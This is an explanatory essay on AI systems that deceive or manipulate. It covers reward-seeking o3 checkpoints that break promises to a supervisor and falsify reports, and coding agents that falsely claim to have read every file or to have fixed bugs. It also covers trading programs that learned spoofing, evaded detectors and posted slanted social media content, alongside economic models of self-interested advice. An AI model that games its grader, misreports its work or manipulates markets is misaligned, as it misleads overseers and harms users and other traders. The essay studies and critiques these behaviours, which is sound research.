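The simulated users in the booking setting both made the request and judged the reply. Much of the training of newer models instead uses an automated grader, which may, for example, run tests on the model's code. A model may then learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly, even when the user or the developer wants something else. This is hard to observe, because the replies that score highly are usually the ones the user and the developer want.

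In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model sides with its grader or its users by changing what it believed each preferred. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes in the style it thinks the grader likes, the model is siding with the grader. For other pairs of copies, they replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.

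The researchers ran this test on four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points during a reinforcement learning run aimed at capability, with no safety training. Later versions sided more strongly with the grader on average across 14 coding tests. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two. The models' choices between users and OpenAI's leadership changed comparatively little.

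The researchers then tested the model's honesty. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but later needed that tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of them, so the gap between the columns came from the documents about a grader that rewarded honesty. The gap also widened in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports.

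These figures don't describe the public version of o3, which also went through safety training, and the coding results may not carry over to ordinary conversation. But they suggest that a model's honesty during testing can be a misleading guide to its honesty in use. A booking assistant with the same tendency might admit every failure when it expects somebody to compare its replies with the tool's record, but stop admitting them when it expects only a rating.

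### Coding agents that report on their own work

Of the agents in wide use, coding agents are the most similar to the booking assistant. They edit files, run tests and then tell a developer what they did, and the developer often reads only that report.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked agents built on twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files. All the files fit within each model's context window, and a file counted as read if the agent read even one line of it. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything. In another 27.5%, it didn't mention the gap, although the instructions asked it to describe what it had covered. Agents that falsely claimed a full review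 missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Reports from ordinary work contain similar errors. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real conversations with developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also studied claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected. Of those they could classify, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent said it had repaired a database, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. Unlike the traveller with no ticket, that user could check at once, but sorting out such problems still took users an average of 4.3 more messages. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies users' accounts of failed delegation, counts 679 cases, or 10.3%, in which an agent misreported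 its own actions. The 10.3% isn't an estimate of how often agents do this, because people write about failures more than successes.

None of these three studies shows that a reward for approval caused the false reports. An agent may also report falsely because it lost track of a long task and described what it had planned to do. Yang and colleagues do cite the case of Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict the output of software tools. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

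Yang and colleagues also built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare an agent's report with the log of its work, guided by the kinds of false claim they had found. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points more than the same model given a one-sentence request. A reward based on such a detector would let a developer check the agent's claims, which users of the booking assistant could not do. But Yang and colleagues tested the detector on finished reports and did not use it to train an agent. An agent trained against it might learn to write misleading reports that contain no false claim, much as the booking assistant began discouraging its users once the filter blocked its lies.

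## A trading program that learned to write social media posts

A trader can gain from a false statement about a share price if others act on it, because what people believe about the price helps to set it, whereas a coding agent that misreports its work doesn't change the work. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) tested whether a trading program would discover this on its own. The program had one output that bought and sold shares and another that set the tone of social media posts about the same company. Its reward was the change in the value of its holdings.

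David Byrd, a computer scientist at Bowdoin College, had already studied a simpler case, in which a program can mislead other traders only through its orders.

### How an order carries a message

A stock exchange keeps an *order book* for each stock, a list of unfilled bids to buy and offers to sell. If the highest bid is $10.00 and the lowest offer is $10.02, a trader in a hurry can buy at $10.02. A more patient trader can add a bid at $9.99, which stays in the book until somebody accepts it or the trader cancels it. Other traders can see the book, and some use it to forecast the price. When the bids add up to many more shares than the offers, they expect a rise. A large bid therefore changes their expectations even if nobody fills it.

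*Spoofing* means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. A spoofer who has bought 1,000 shares at $10.02 might bid for another 2,500 at $9.99. If other traders mistake this for real demand and raise their own bids to $10.06, the spoofer sells them the 1,000 shares for a profit of $40 and cancels the large bid. The large bid was a false message, but it wasn't cheap talk, because until the spoofer cancelled it, anyone could have accepted it and left the spoofer with 2,500 unwanted shares at a cost of about $25,000.

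US law has banned spoofing since 2010, so researchers study it in *agent-based market simulations*. Separate programs, each with its own money, shares and trading rule, send orders to a simulated exchange. The exchange matches a buyer with a seller whenever their prices meet, and the amount paid becomes the share price. The simulator keeps a queue of events ordered by time. It delivers the earliest event to the program it affects, lets that program respond, and adds the response to the queue with a delay for computation and the network. The programs can therefore react to a fake bid, which isn't possible when replaying old prices because the original traders never saw that bid.

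### A profit-seeking program finds spoofing

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) simulated a market of 1,010 traders. Five hundred placed random orders around a private valuation, 500 traded when the price strayed from their estimate of the share's worth, and ten fast traders read the order book. Byrd then added a program that learned by reinforcement. At each step, it received a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares and whether the price had reached its profit target, and chose among up to six actions. Its reward, which made no reference to spoofing, was the profit on each completed trade minus a small fee for every message to the exchange.

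One version of the program could only buy immediately, sell or wait. After ten simulated days of training, it earned about $405 a day. A second version could also place, renew and cancel bids just below the market price. Its orders came to resemble those of a spoofing program that Byrd had written by hand. It earned $61,764 a day with bids for 2,500 shares and $120,997 a day with bids for 1,500.

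To discover spoofing, the learner only had to put ready-made moves in the right order. Byrd had already checked, using a fixed strategy with the same six actions, that spoofing was possible and profitable in this market. But placing and cancelling bids are ordinary actions for a trading program, and a firm that allowed them would create much the same opportunity.

The damage to other traders was far larger than the program's profit. Byrd gives the other traders' results as averages per trader. When these averages are multiplied by the number of traders, the gains and losses cancel almost exactly, as they should when money only changes hands. With 2,500-share bids, the ten book readers together lost about $7.0 million a day, and less than 1% of this went to the spoofer. The rest went to the thousand simpler traders, probably because the book readers normally profit at their expense.

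### A detector in the reward

To discourage spoofing, Byrd first trained a neural network to recognise it. The network learned from 2.6 million sequences of twenty actions, about 3% of which came from his hand-written spoofer. Its input showed only whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the buy or sell side. On about 520,000 sequences that it hadn't trained on, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case.

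He then used the detector in two ways. The first was to reduce the program's reward when its recent actions looked suspicious. If a trade made $1,000 and the detector scored those actions at 0.9 out of 1, the program received a reward of only $100. The second was to score the sequence that each possible next action would produce, and make the program less likely to choose actions that led to suspicious sequences.

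| Program | Average daily profit | Detector's average score | Combined daily loss of the ten book readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only buy at once, sell or wait | $405 | 0.00 | $14,000 |
| Can also place and cancel waiting bids | $61,764 | 0.76 | $7.0 million |
| The same, with a reduced reward | $19,987 | 0.07 | $786,000 |
| The same, with screened actions | $21,871 | 0.04 | $768,000 |

Both methods cut the profit by about two thirds and the detector's score by at least nine tenths. They also removed the unguided program's rare but enormous losses, which Byrd thinks happened when other traders accepted its fake bids.

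His conclusion that the guided programs stay profitable without learning to spoof looks too generous. They still earned about fifty times as much as the program that couldn't cancel, and the book readers still lost about fifty-five times as much. Patient bidding may be that profitable without spoofing. The programs may also have kept spoofing about a tenth as often, or found a version that the detector didn't recognise. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it defines spoofing as whatever the detector scores highly, and the same detector shaped the training.

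Byrd concedes that this kind of guidance can only restrain behaviour that the detector recognises. He also describes work by Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman, who trained a spoofer against a detector and found that it learned to disguise its orders as ordinary market making. A better check on the guided traders would use market prices instead of orders, measuring whether prices rose while the traders' bids were in the book and fell back once the bids were cancelled.

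### Moving a price with orders that are meant

Traders can also mislead others with orders they intend to carry out. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, summarises experiments that Goldstein ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. Several learning programs traded on information about an asset's true value. The market also contained *momentum traders*, who buy when a price has been rising and sell when it has been falling.

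When the value rose, the programs bought so heavily that the price went well above it. The momentum traders then bought too, and the programs gradually sold to them until the price returned to the true value. Every order was real, and the programs communicated only through the price. Nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

Cooperation of this kind is hard to sustain. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains that once a large bubble has formed, individual traders no longer benefit from following the plan to unwind it together. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a trader who broke the agreement. The programs overcame these problems with rules that changed their behaviour when the price crossed certain thresholds. They needed a planning component, which anticipates how today's trades will affect later opportunities. The strategy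 took hold when momentum trading was strong.

Programs without that component did learn a simpler form of collusion, in which they all traded less aggressively and kept more of the profit. In quiet markets, they held back because an aggressive trade would lead the others to trade aggressively too. They also held back in very noisy markets, but by mistake, because they had learned to avoid aggressive trading altogether after a few unlucky losses. Goldstein calls the second case "artificial stupidity", and it harms the market in much the same way as the first.

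He argues that such results should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because a program's behavior can't be affected by awareness of being in a laboratory. This argument applies to the learning programs, which might be the same in a real market, but not to the momentum traders. The researchers invented those traders and decided how strongly they would follow the price, and the manipulation depends on that strength.

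### A program with two outputs

Byrd's 2025 experiment adds the speech channel. It replays every order that Nasdaq, the US exchange, received for eight companies and one index fund on five days, rather than inventing the whole market. His simulator, described in *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams* (Byrd, 2025), can rebuild the order book at any moment of a past day and then let new programs add their own orders to it alongside the historical ones. The historical traders can't respond to the new programs, so their orders arrive just as they did on the day.

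Byrd used an artificial social media feed and kept it offline to avoid accidentally committing securities fraud. For about a hundred randomly chosen moments in each minute of trading, he gave the last ten orders to a small language model, Meta's Llama 3.2, and had it write a post as an opinionated analyst or day trader. The tone of the day traders' posts matched the direction of the next real order, so the feed contained some useful information.

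About once a minute, a simple trading program called the listener took a random sample of recent posts from this feed and used a second language model to label each one negative, neutral or positive, with a confidence score. It added up the scores for each label and traded in the direction of the one with the highest total, on the assumption that the mood of the feed predicts the next price move. That assumption is common on investment forums but doubtful. *Assessing The Impact of AI Agents Influence on Financial Markets*, a student project by Jorgensen that Byrd supervised, compared the mood on Reddit with GameStop's share price during the surge of 2021 and found that the mood followed the price.

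The learning trader acted about every thirty seconds. It received its own holdings, its open orders and twenty snapshots of the order book taken five seconds apart, but it couldn't read the feed. It chose how many shares to buy or sell, and could own up to 1,000 shares or be *short* by up to 1,000, meaning it had sold borrowed shares and would profit if the price fell. It also chose a number between −1 and 1 for the tone of its next post. Byrd first gave the language model the number itself, but the results were inconsistent, so he converted it into phrases such as "extremely negative". The model then used recent orders and any information it had about the company to write a post in that tone, which was added to the listener's feed.

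The reward was the percentage change in the trader's portfolio since its last action. Nobody told the program what either output did. If posting in a certain tone tended to come before a gain, training would make the program more likely to repeat it, just as it would with a profitable purchase.

The trading program supplied only a tone for the posts, and the language model, which had no information about the program's holdings, made up the reasons, including falsehoods. One post falsely claimed that somebody had sold 10,000 Apple shares within minutes and accused other traders of a *pump and dump*, the scheme of buying an asset, praising it falsely to raise its price and then selling. Another said its author was betting on a fall while waiting for the price to bounce.

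### Profits with and without posts

Byrd ran 180 trials in which the trader and the listener were in the same market but the trader couldn't post, and 180 in which it could, with 20 trials per share in each condition. He reports the results as daily profits, although each test covered one hour of trading.

| Share | Trader without posts | Trader with posts | Trader's change | Listener's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
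| Apple | $570 | $893 | +$323 | +$1 |
| AMD | $437 | $1,200 | +$762 | −$7 |
| Amazon | $773 | $1,086 | +$312 | −$58 |
| Google | $742 | $299 | −$443 | −$10 |
| Intel | $95 | $117 | +$22 | −$2 |
| Nvidia | $751 | $1,273 | +$521 | +$16 |
| Palantir | $33 | −$15 | −$48 | +$8 |
| SPY (index fund) | $568 | $1,032 | +$464 | +$22 |
| Tesla | $826 | $1,344 | +$518 | +$8 |
| Average | $533 | $803 | +$270 | −$2 |

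The trader's average profit rose by 50%, and the listener's average loss grew by 14%, from $17.30 to $19.75. Byrd concludes that the program learned to use its posts to push the listener into trades that benefited the program.

The 50% increase is less certain than it looks because profits varied widely between runs. Without posts, the trader's profits on Nvidia averaged $751 with a standard deviation of $2,503. Byrd gives no significance test. If the runs are independent, his published averages and spreads imply a standard error of about $197 for the $270 gain, so the 95% interval for the gain is about -$120 to $660. Comparing runs from the same day might give a more precise estimate, but would require the individual results.

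There is some evidence in the program's favour, as the median profit rose for eight of the nine shares, a more consistent improvement than in the average profit. If posting made no difference and each share were a separate coin toss, the median would rise for at least eight shares only 2% of the time. But the shares aren't independent, because large technology shares often move together and all nine results come from the same five days.

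The trials without posts show how far an average can drift for other reasons. Before putting the two programs together, Byrd had tested the trader alone. Adding a listener that couldn't yet hear from it changed the trader's average on Tesla from $164 to $826, and on AMD from $837 to $437. These changes are about as large as the ones he attributes to posting. (His text gives the average for the trader alone as $532.87, but that figure belongs to the trials with both programs. The table for the trader alone averages $518.11, which also fits the gain of about $14 that he reports from adding the listener.)

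All of these profits come from data the trader had already seen. It trained on the same hour five times, then traded that hour again in the test. When Byrd tested it alone on a later half hour of the same day, its average profit was $20. He defends using familiar data on the grounds that he wanted to study how the programs interact and didn't need a trader that could beat the market. That is a fair reason, but it means the experiment tests only whether a program can learn to exploit a listener in an hour it has practised, not whether it could do so on another day.

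### Where the extra profit came from

The listener lost an average of $2.45 more when the trader could post, much less than one would expect if the trader had made its extra $270 by fooling the listener. Amazon accounts for all of that additional loss. Across the other eight shares, the listener did slightly better when the trader could post. It also did better on Nvidia, Tesla and SPY, three of the four shares on which posting seemed to help the trader most.

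The trader's orders seem to have hurt the listener more than its posts did. The listener made an average profit of $10.91 when it was alone in the market, but lost an average of $17.30 when it shared the market with a trader that did not post. This drop of about $28 was more than ten times the further loss after the trader began posting.

Manipulation could still explain the gain if the listener's purchases pushed up the price and the trader then sold to the historical buyers, who can't lower their bids or leave. Earning an extra $270 on a full holding of 1,000 shares would require a price move of 27 cents, or a little over a fifth of a cent on each of 120 trades of that size.

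But the trader could achieve little through the listener. The listener's results varied only about 4% to 10% as much as the trader's, depending on the share, which suggests that it traded in much smaller amounts. It was also hard to influence, because the trader added only two posts a minute to a feed of about a hundred. If the listener sampled the feed evenly, about one in fifty of the posts it read came from the trader, enough to change its verdict only when the other posts were almost evenly split.

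Some of the published figures are also evidence against manipulation. On SPY, the trader's worst run lost $3,344.45 both with and without posts. An identical loss is hard to explain unless the trader made the same trades at the same prices in both runs, in which case the posts had no effect on the result. The best SPY runs gained about $3,240 with or without posts, nearly as much as the worst runs lost. For Nvidia and Tesla, the best gains and worst losses were also similar in size in the trials without posts. A program that took the largest position it could and held it for the hour would produce this pattern, because it would win or lose about the same amount depending on whether it had picked the right direction.

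On that reading, the posting trader did better mainly because it picked the wrong direction less often. The lower quartile on SPY rose from a loss of $1,975 to a gain of $238, while the best run barely changed, and Nvidia's results follow the same pattern. If the trader were profiting by pushing prices up, its good runs should have improved too. Tesla is the exception. Its best run nearly doubled, from $3,545 to $6,789, so that run would be a good place to look for manipulation. A single bad run can also be misleading. Palantir's average fell because of one trial that lost $4,047.

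Adding a second output might have changed how the program trained, for instance by altering which trades it tried. One could test this by letting the trader post to a feed that the listener never reads, or by replacing its chosen tone with a random one before the language model writes the post. If profits still rose, the listener could not be the reason.

### Whether the tone followed the position

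A program can profit from its posts only if their tone depends on what it holds. To a first approximation,

gain from a post = h × k × t

where h is the number of shares held, negative for a short position, t is the tone from −1 to 1, and k is the price move in dollars that the most enthusiastic post would cause. If k is one cent, the most enthusiastic post earns $10 for a trader with 1,000 shares and costs $10 for a trader who is short by 1,000. A program that praised every share would gain nothing on average if it was short as often as it was long. To profit, it has to praise what it owns and disparage what it has sold short.

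The simulator had both numbers for every action, so it would be easy to check whether they moved together, but Byrd doesn't report this. He infers from the higher profits that the program learned to control its tone, and writes that it "potentially executes" a pump and dump. His later paper on the simulator is firmer, saying that such a trader "can effectively learn" to control the tone of its posts to manipulate another trader.

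Even a close match between tone and holdings wouldn't prove deception. The trader had practised the same hour five times, so it may have learned when the price was about to rise. In that case, buying and then posting enthusiastically would be self-interested, but the enthusiasm would be justified, and a listener who followed it would make money. A pump and dump also requires the trader to buy, then praise, then sell before the price falls back. The reward encourages buying and praising right away, because the portfolio gains value as soon as the price rises. The trader would lose that reward if it still held when the price fell, but it has a reason to sell only if it learns that the rise won't last.

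Byrd (2025), in *The Accidental Pump and Dump*, returned to the subject at a conference on AI in finance in Singapore that November. To justify the title, an experiment would have to show that the program buys before it posts praise, that its posts raise the price, and that it sells afterwards. The result would be more convincing if the listener could learn. The listener in the February experiment keeps relying on the feed however much money it loses, and Byrd suggests replacing it with a program that could learn when to stop.

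The word "accidental" raises a legal difficulty. The lawyer Joe Hall observes in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that the law on manipulation has always assumed an actor who intends to mislead the market. In Byrd's experiment, the trading program chose a number without being told what it meant, and the language model wrote false claims without being told what position they might serve, so it would be hard to find that intent in either of them. Spoofing law has the same gap, because reckless trading isn't enough to count as spoofing under the CFTC's guidance. Goldstein concludes that regulators may have to stop relying on evidence of intent or communication when the traders are programs.

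As a preventive measure, Byrd suggests guiding the content and timing of posts during training, much as he did with spoofing. Outsiders would find this harder to supervise than spoofing. An exchange can spot spoofing in its own records, but it doesn't see who wrote which post, and a social media company doesn't see who holds which shares. The firm that runs the program has both records. It could also stop the program from posting, which on Byrd's averages would cost a third of the profit, if the posts were what earned that third.

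## A market insider who publishes advice and trades on the reaction

The listener in Byrd's market kept trading on the feed no matter how much money it lost. Human investors can learn, and once they know that a speaker profits from being believed, they have good reason to stop believing the speaker. If they always did, the speaker's advice would stop moving the market without any outside intervention.

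*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a listener can learn from cheap talk. The speaker knows a number that the listener doesn't, and wants the listener to act as if the number were somewhat different. The paper proves that the speaker in effect reports only a range containing the number.

Suppose a share is worth anything between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely. An analyst who knows the value wants investors to price the share $10 above it, and dislikes a price that is either higher or lower than that. The analyst can't credibly name an exact value, because investors would subtract the $10 and the analyst would then add more. But investors can believe the analyst if the only options are to say "under $30", which leads them to price the share at $15, or "over $30", which leads them to price it at $65. If the share is worth exactly $30,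 the analyst wants a price of $40, which is equally far from $15 and $65. If it is worth less than $30, the analyst prefers $15, and if it is worth more, the analyst prefers $65, so the statement is always true. If the analyst wants the price to be $25 or more too high, no such dividing line exists and investors learn nothing from the analyst's statement.

Somebody who owns a share usually wants the highest price they can get, so they would praise it whatever they knew. Investors who understand this ignore the praise. Hiding the position doesn't help a trader who will speak only once. Gelsomini, in *Public Disclosure by ‘Small’ Traders*, shows that if prices reacted to such a trader's disclosure, the trader would use the reaction to deceive the market, so investors who foresee this don't react.

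The objection is therefore correct about a speaker whom everyone knows to be self-interested. But investors often don't know whether a speaker is trying to inform them or to profit from them. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models this uncertainty. Accurate reports build a reputation, and at some point a dishonest speaker may gain most by sacrificing that reputation to mislead listeners.

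### An insider who is sometimes wrong

*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to speakers whose private information is imperfect. The insider may be a company executive, a financial journalist or a guru with a newsletter. In each round, the insider receives a private signal about whether a share's value is high or low, then publishes a forecast. Investors set a price in response, and the insider secretly trades at that price. The true value then becomes public.

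An honest insider always reports the signal, while an opportunist says whatever earns the most over time. Investors know how accurate the signals are but not which kind of insider they have, so they revise their trust after each round. In equilibrium, the price reflects the chance of a lie, and the opportunist weighs the profit from lying now against the loss of trust.

Take a drug company whose share will be worth $100 if a regulator approves its drug and nothing otherwise. Approval has an even chance, so the share costs $50. The insider's signal is right 80% of the time. Investors think there is a 90% chance that the insider is honest, and they expect an opportunist to lie. If the insider says "buy", the chance of approval is

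0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

and the price rises to $74. If the insider says "sell", it falls to $26.

An opportunist whose signal points to approval expects the share to be worth $80. Telling the truth and buying at $74 earns $6 on average, while saying "sell" and buying at $26 earns $54. If the signal points to rejection, the opportunist can say "buy" and sell borrowed shares at $74, for the same expected profit of $54.

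After a false "sell", there is an 80% chance that the regulator approves the drug and the advice looks wrong. Investors then lower the probability that the insider is honest to

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

They can't go lower, because honest insiders are wrong one time in five. In the other 20% of cases, the lie turns out to be true by chance, and trust rises to 97%.

Now suppose there is a second and last round with a new share. Even after a wrong call, "sell" lowers the price from $50 to $38.46, so the opportunist can profit from the same lie again. An insider whose signal is never wrong has no such cover:

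| | Signal right 80% of the time | Signal always right |
|---|---|---|
| Price after a false "sell" | $26 | $10 |
| Expected profit from the lie | $54 | $90 |
| Expected profit from the truth | $6 | $10 |
| Trust after a wrong call | 69% | 0% |
| Price after "sell" in the next round, following a wrong call | $38.46 | $50 |
| Expected second-round profit lost by lying in the first | $10 | $50 |

A single lie exposes the perfectly informed insider, and investors then ignore everything the insider says. The lie is still profitable in this short example because it earns $80 more than the truth immediately and loses only $50 later. If the second round were twice as large, the later loss would be $100, and the opportunist would no longer lie every time. With the 80% signal, the second round would have to be nearly five times as large to have that effect.

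### How long trust lasts

An opportunist who lies in every round soon loses the market's trust. Each wrong call cuts the odds that the adviser is honest to a quarter of what they were, and each right call quadruples them. If the odds start at nine to one, trust falls below 50% once wrong calls outnumber right ones by two, and the advice then stops moving the price. This takes three or four rounds on average.

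An opportunist does much better by lying less often. One who lies a quarter of the time is right in 65% of rounds, which is hard to distinguish from an honest insider's 80% over a short record. Even if investors know that opportunists lie this often, one wrong call lowers their trust only from 90% to 84%, and trust takes roughly 40 rounds to fall to one half. Each lie also earns more, because investors are less suspicious of a "sell" and push the price down to $21.50 instead of $26.

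Investors have good reason to keep listening. At 90% trust, a "buy" comes true at least 74% of the time, while anyone who ignored it would face 50-50 odds. Their trust also never reaches zero, because an honest insider could have made the same wrong calls through bad luck, but it gets very close if the opportunist keeps lying for long enough. For manipulation to continue indefinitely, Benabou and Laroque must also assume that an insider's character may change from time to time, as when a newsletter gets a new editor. Old mistakes then count for less, trust recovers, and an opportunist can exploit it again.

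### Investors who publish what they hold

Activist short sellers short a company's shares and then publish a report on what is wrong with the company. They argue that the profit pays for their research. In the example, an honest researcher whose signal is good buys at $50, publishes, and sells at $74. The $24 profit covers the cost of the research, and the price is now more accurate.

*How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (2016), by Alexander Ljungqvist and Wenlan Qian, supports this defence. It found that investors too small to correct the price of an overpriced share by trading alone could do so by publishing their evidence, which led existing shareholders to sell.

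Other evidence fits the opportunist. Aggarwal and Wu (2006) examined cases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had taken action against manipulators. The manipulators were typically people who plausibly had private information, such as company insiders and brokers. Prices rose during the manipulation and fell afterwards, as one would expect if the rise had little to do with the company's value. But the sample includes only people the SEC caught, so it can't show how common manipulation is among everyone who publishes and trades.

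Joshua Mitts's *Short and Distort* (2020) examines 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on companies. Share prices fell after the attacks and then rebounded sharply. Mitts compared writing styles and found signs that authors who had lost credibility switched to new names. In Benabou and Laroque's model, an insider's bad record carries over to the next round. An author who can change names escapes that record, as long as readers give newcomers some trust.

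The most prominent recent case involves Andrew Left, who used his own name and published as Citron Research. In June 2026, a Los Angeles jury convicted him of a securities fraud scheme and 12 counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him on four other counts. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California describes one of his trades in *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*. In November 2018, Left took positions that would gain if the chip maker Nvidia rose, including options that expired three days later. He then posted, with the shares at about $143.64, that Citron was buying and that "We see $165 before we see $120." Less than two hours later, with the shares at $150 to $151, he sold everything he had bought before the post and made at least $960,000. The next day the price fell to $144.

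Prosecutors didn't have to show that Left's research was false. Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026) notes that regulators went on to pursue some of the companies he had attacked. According to Law Street Media's *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question*, Left testified that "Everything I wrote was what I believed to be true." The deception concerned his own trading plans. A reader who sees "Citron buys" takes the purchase as a sign of confidence and may not guess that the buyer will sell by lunchtime.

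A quick sale doesn't prove that the publisher lied. The honest researcher in the example also sells right after publishing, at $74 despite expecting $80, because most of the information is already in the price. The preset orders are stronger evidence. According to the Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme*, Left entered orders to trade against his recommendations before he published them, so he was already planning those trades when he posted.

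### Warnings, trade reports and bans

Left had printed a disclaimer that he might trade at any time. Prosecutors argued that he knew he *would* trade and should have said so. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reports that Muddy Waters, which already warned readers that it intended to start buying back "a substantial majority" of its borrowed shares on publication, added the words "possibly all". Its founder, Carson Block, objects that the court took a rule meant for companies that sell shares to the public and applied it to a commentator who owes his readers no such duty.

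Readers can learn from a warning like this not to treat the author's position as a long-term bet, but they can't use it to recognise an opportunist, because honest and dishonest authors can print the same warning.

Reports of actual trades are more informative. The opportunist in the example says "sell" and buys. If the law requires the insider to publish that purchase within a few days, investors can compare it with the advice without waiting for the drug decision. An honest insider who wrongly expects a rejection doesn't buy, so investors can tell the mistake from a lie. The report identifies the liar almost as reliably as a perfect signal would. Since 2002, US company officers and directors have had to report their trades within about two days, but an outside commentator like Left generally doesn't have to.

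Gelsomini finds a weakness in compulsory reporting of trades. If investors treat reported purchases as good news, someone with no inside information can buy, wait for the report to raise the price, and sell. People who seldom have inside information are most tempted to bluff this way, because a chief executive who often has it loses more future profit if a bluff pushes the price the wrong way and investors stop reacting. Gelsomini also finds that investors who profit when the market reacts to their trades will report informative trades voluntarily, so compulsory reporting adds less than one might expect.

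The American *short-swing rule* makes officers and directors give up any profit from buying and selling their company's shares within six months. In Gelsomini's model, this stops the bluffing. It also discourages useful trades, such as selling after good news has pushed the price too high. The rule alone wouldn't stop the lie in the example if the opportunist were willing to hold the share for over six months, because that scheme requires only a purchase.

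A ban on trading around one's own statements stops the lying, because in this model an insider who can't profit from the reaction has no reason to lie. "Buy" would then move the price all the way to $80. Benabou and Laroque conclude that such limits may be necessary where honesty is hard to verify. But the ban also takes away the honest researcher's $24. If nobody else pays for the research, there is no advice and the price stays at $50. A ban therefore makes more sense for executives, who learn about the drug through their jobs, than for outsiders who have to pay to find out.

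### What investors have to know

The investors in Benabou and Laroque's model know how often honest insiders are wrong and how often opportunists lie, and they remember every recommendation. If they instead took each recommendation at face value, a false "sell" would lower the price to $20 and earn the opportunist $60 in every round. Real investors are probably between these two extremes, and few have 40 comparable recommendations by the same person to learn from.

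They also need to see how things turned out. Camara points out in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* that an expert's prediction often affects how much the public learns about the outcome, so the expert can influence the evidence used to judge the prediction. If a hostile report stops the drug company from raising money for its last clinical trial, nobody finds out whether the drug worked, and the author's record shows a company that failed as predicted.

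Advisers with good motives can still give inaccurate advice. *Advisors and Asset Prices* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2007) models a market in which every adviser wants the best for investors, but only some advisers understand a new technology. The others give forecasts that are too low. Those who understand it exaggerate to show that they aren't among the ignorant, and investors who take them literally push the price too high. The bubble is largest when some investors see through the exaggeration and others don't.

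## Simulated markets where language models trade and post

The investors in these models calculate how far to trust an adviser, while the listener in Byrd's market always trusts the feed. A language model that reads posts and trades on them could behave either way. Researchers have begun to build whole markets from language models, which write the posts, read them and move the price with their orders. The results depend heavily on the prompts. We learn little when a model chases trends after being prompted to act as a trend-chasing investor, but we learn more when a model cheats without being told to, because it found that tactic itself.

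### A hundred investors and a forum

*TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a stock market with 100 traders, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They traded ten indexes of large Shanghai companies over five months of 2023 and read real news from that period. Their personas came from the records of 639 users of Xueqiu, a Chinese investment forum. A persona might, for example, sell winning shares quickly and hold on to losing ones, or prefer shares with a small chance of a large gain. About 40% of the traders analysed fundamentals such as earnings, and the rest followed price trends.

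A trader starts the day by reading forum posts from others who trade in similar industries, and can like, dislike or repost them. It then reads the news, searches for more, and rewrites its *belief*, a paragraph about the economy, share valuations, the market trend, the mood of other investors and its own skill. Next it decides what to trade and at what price, and a simulated exchange matches the orders. Finally it writes a post to comment on an event, explain its trades or predict the market. The forum favours recent posts with many likes, so popular opinions spread.

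In the simulation, optimism and prices rose together and later fell together. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which optimists' buying raises the price and confirms their optimism until the price collapses. But the same pattern would appear if beliefs merely followed prices, and the prompts could encourage this by showing traders their returns and asking what they think of the market trend. The paper doesn't include a run without the forum, which would have shown how much the posts contributed.

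### What the rumours did

To study how information spreads, the researchers sent each day's most important news to the best-connected traders. In a second version, they replaced some of it with invented bad news, such as a report that a large shipping company was close to bankruptcy.

Traders in the rumour market valued assets 27.5% lower than traders in the ordinary market did. The ratio of sell orders to buy orders rose from 0.495 to 0.997. The paper calls this panic selling, although about half of the orders were still to buy. A chart in the paper shows prices falling sharply in the rumour market and staying fairly stable in the ordinary one, but the paper gives no figure for the fall.

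The best-connected traders received more likes, and a few traders got far more reposts than anyone else. Yang and colleagues call these traders opinion leaders. How much they contributed to the price fall is unknown, because the researchers always gave the rumours to well-connected traders first.

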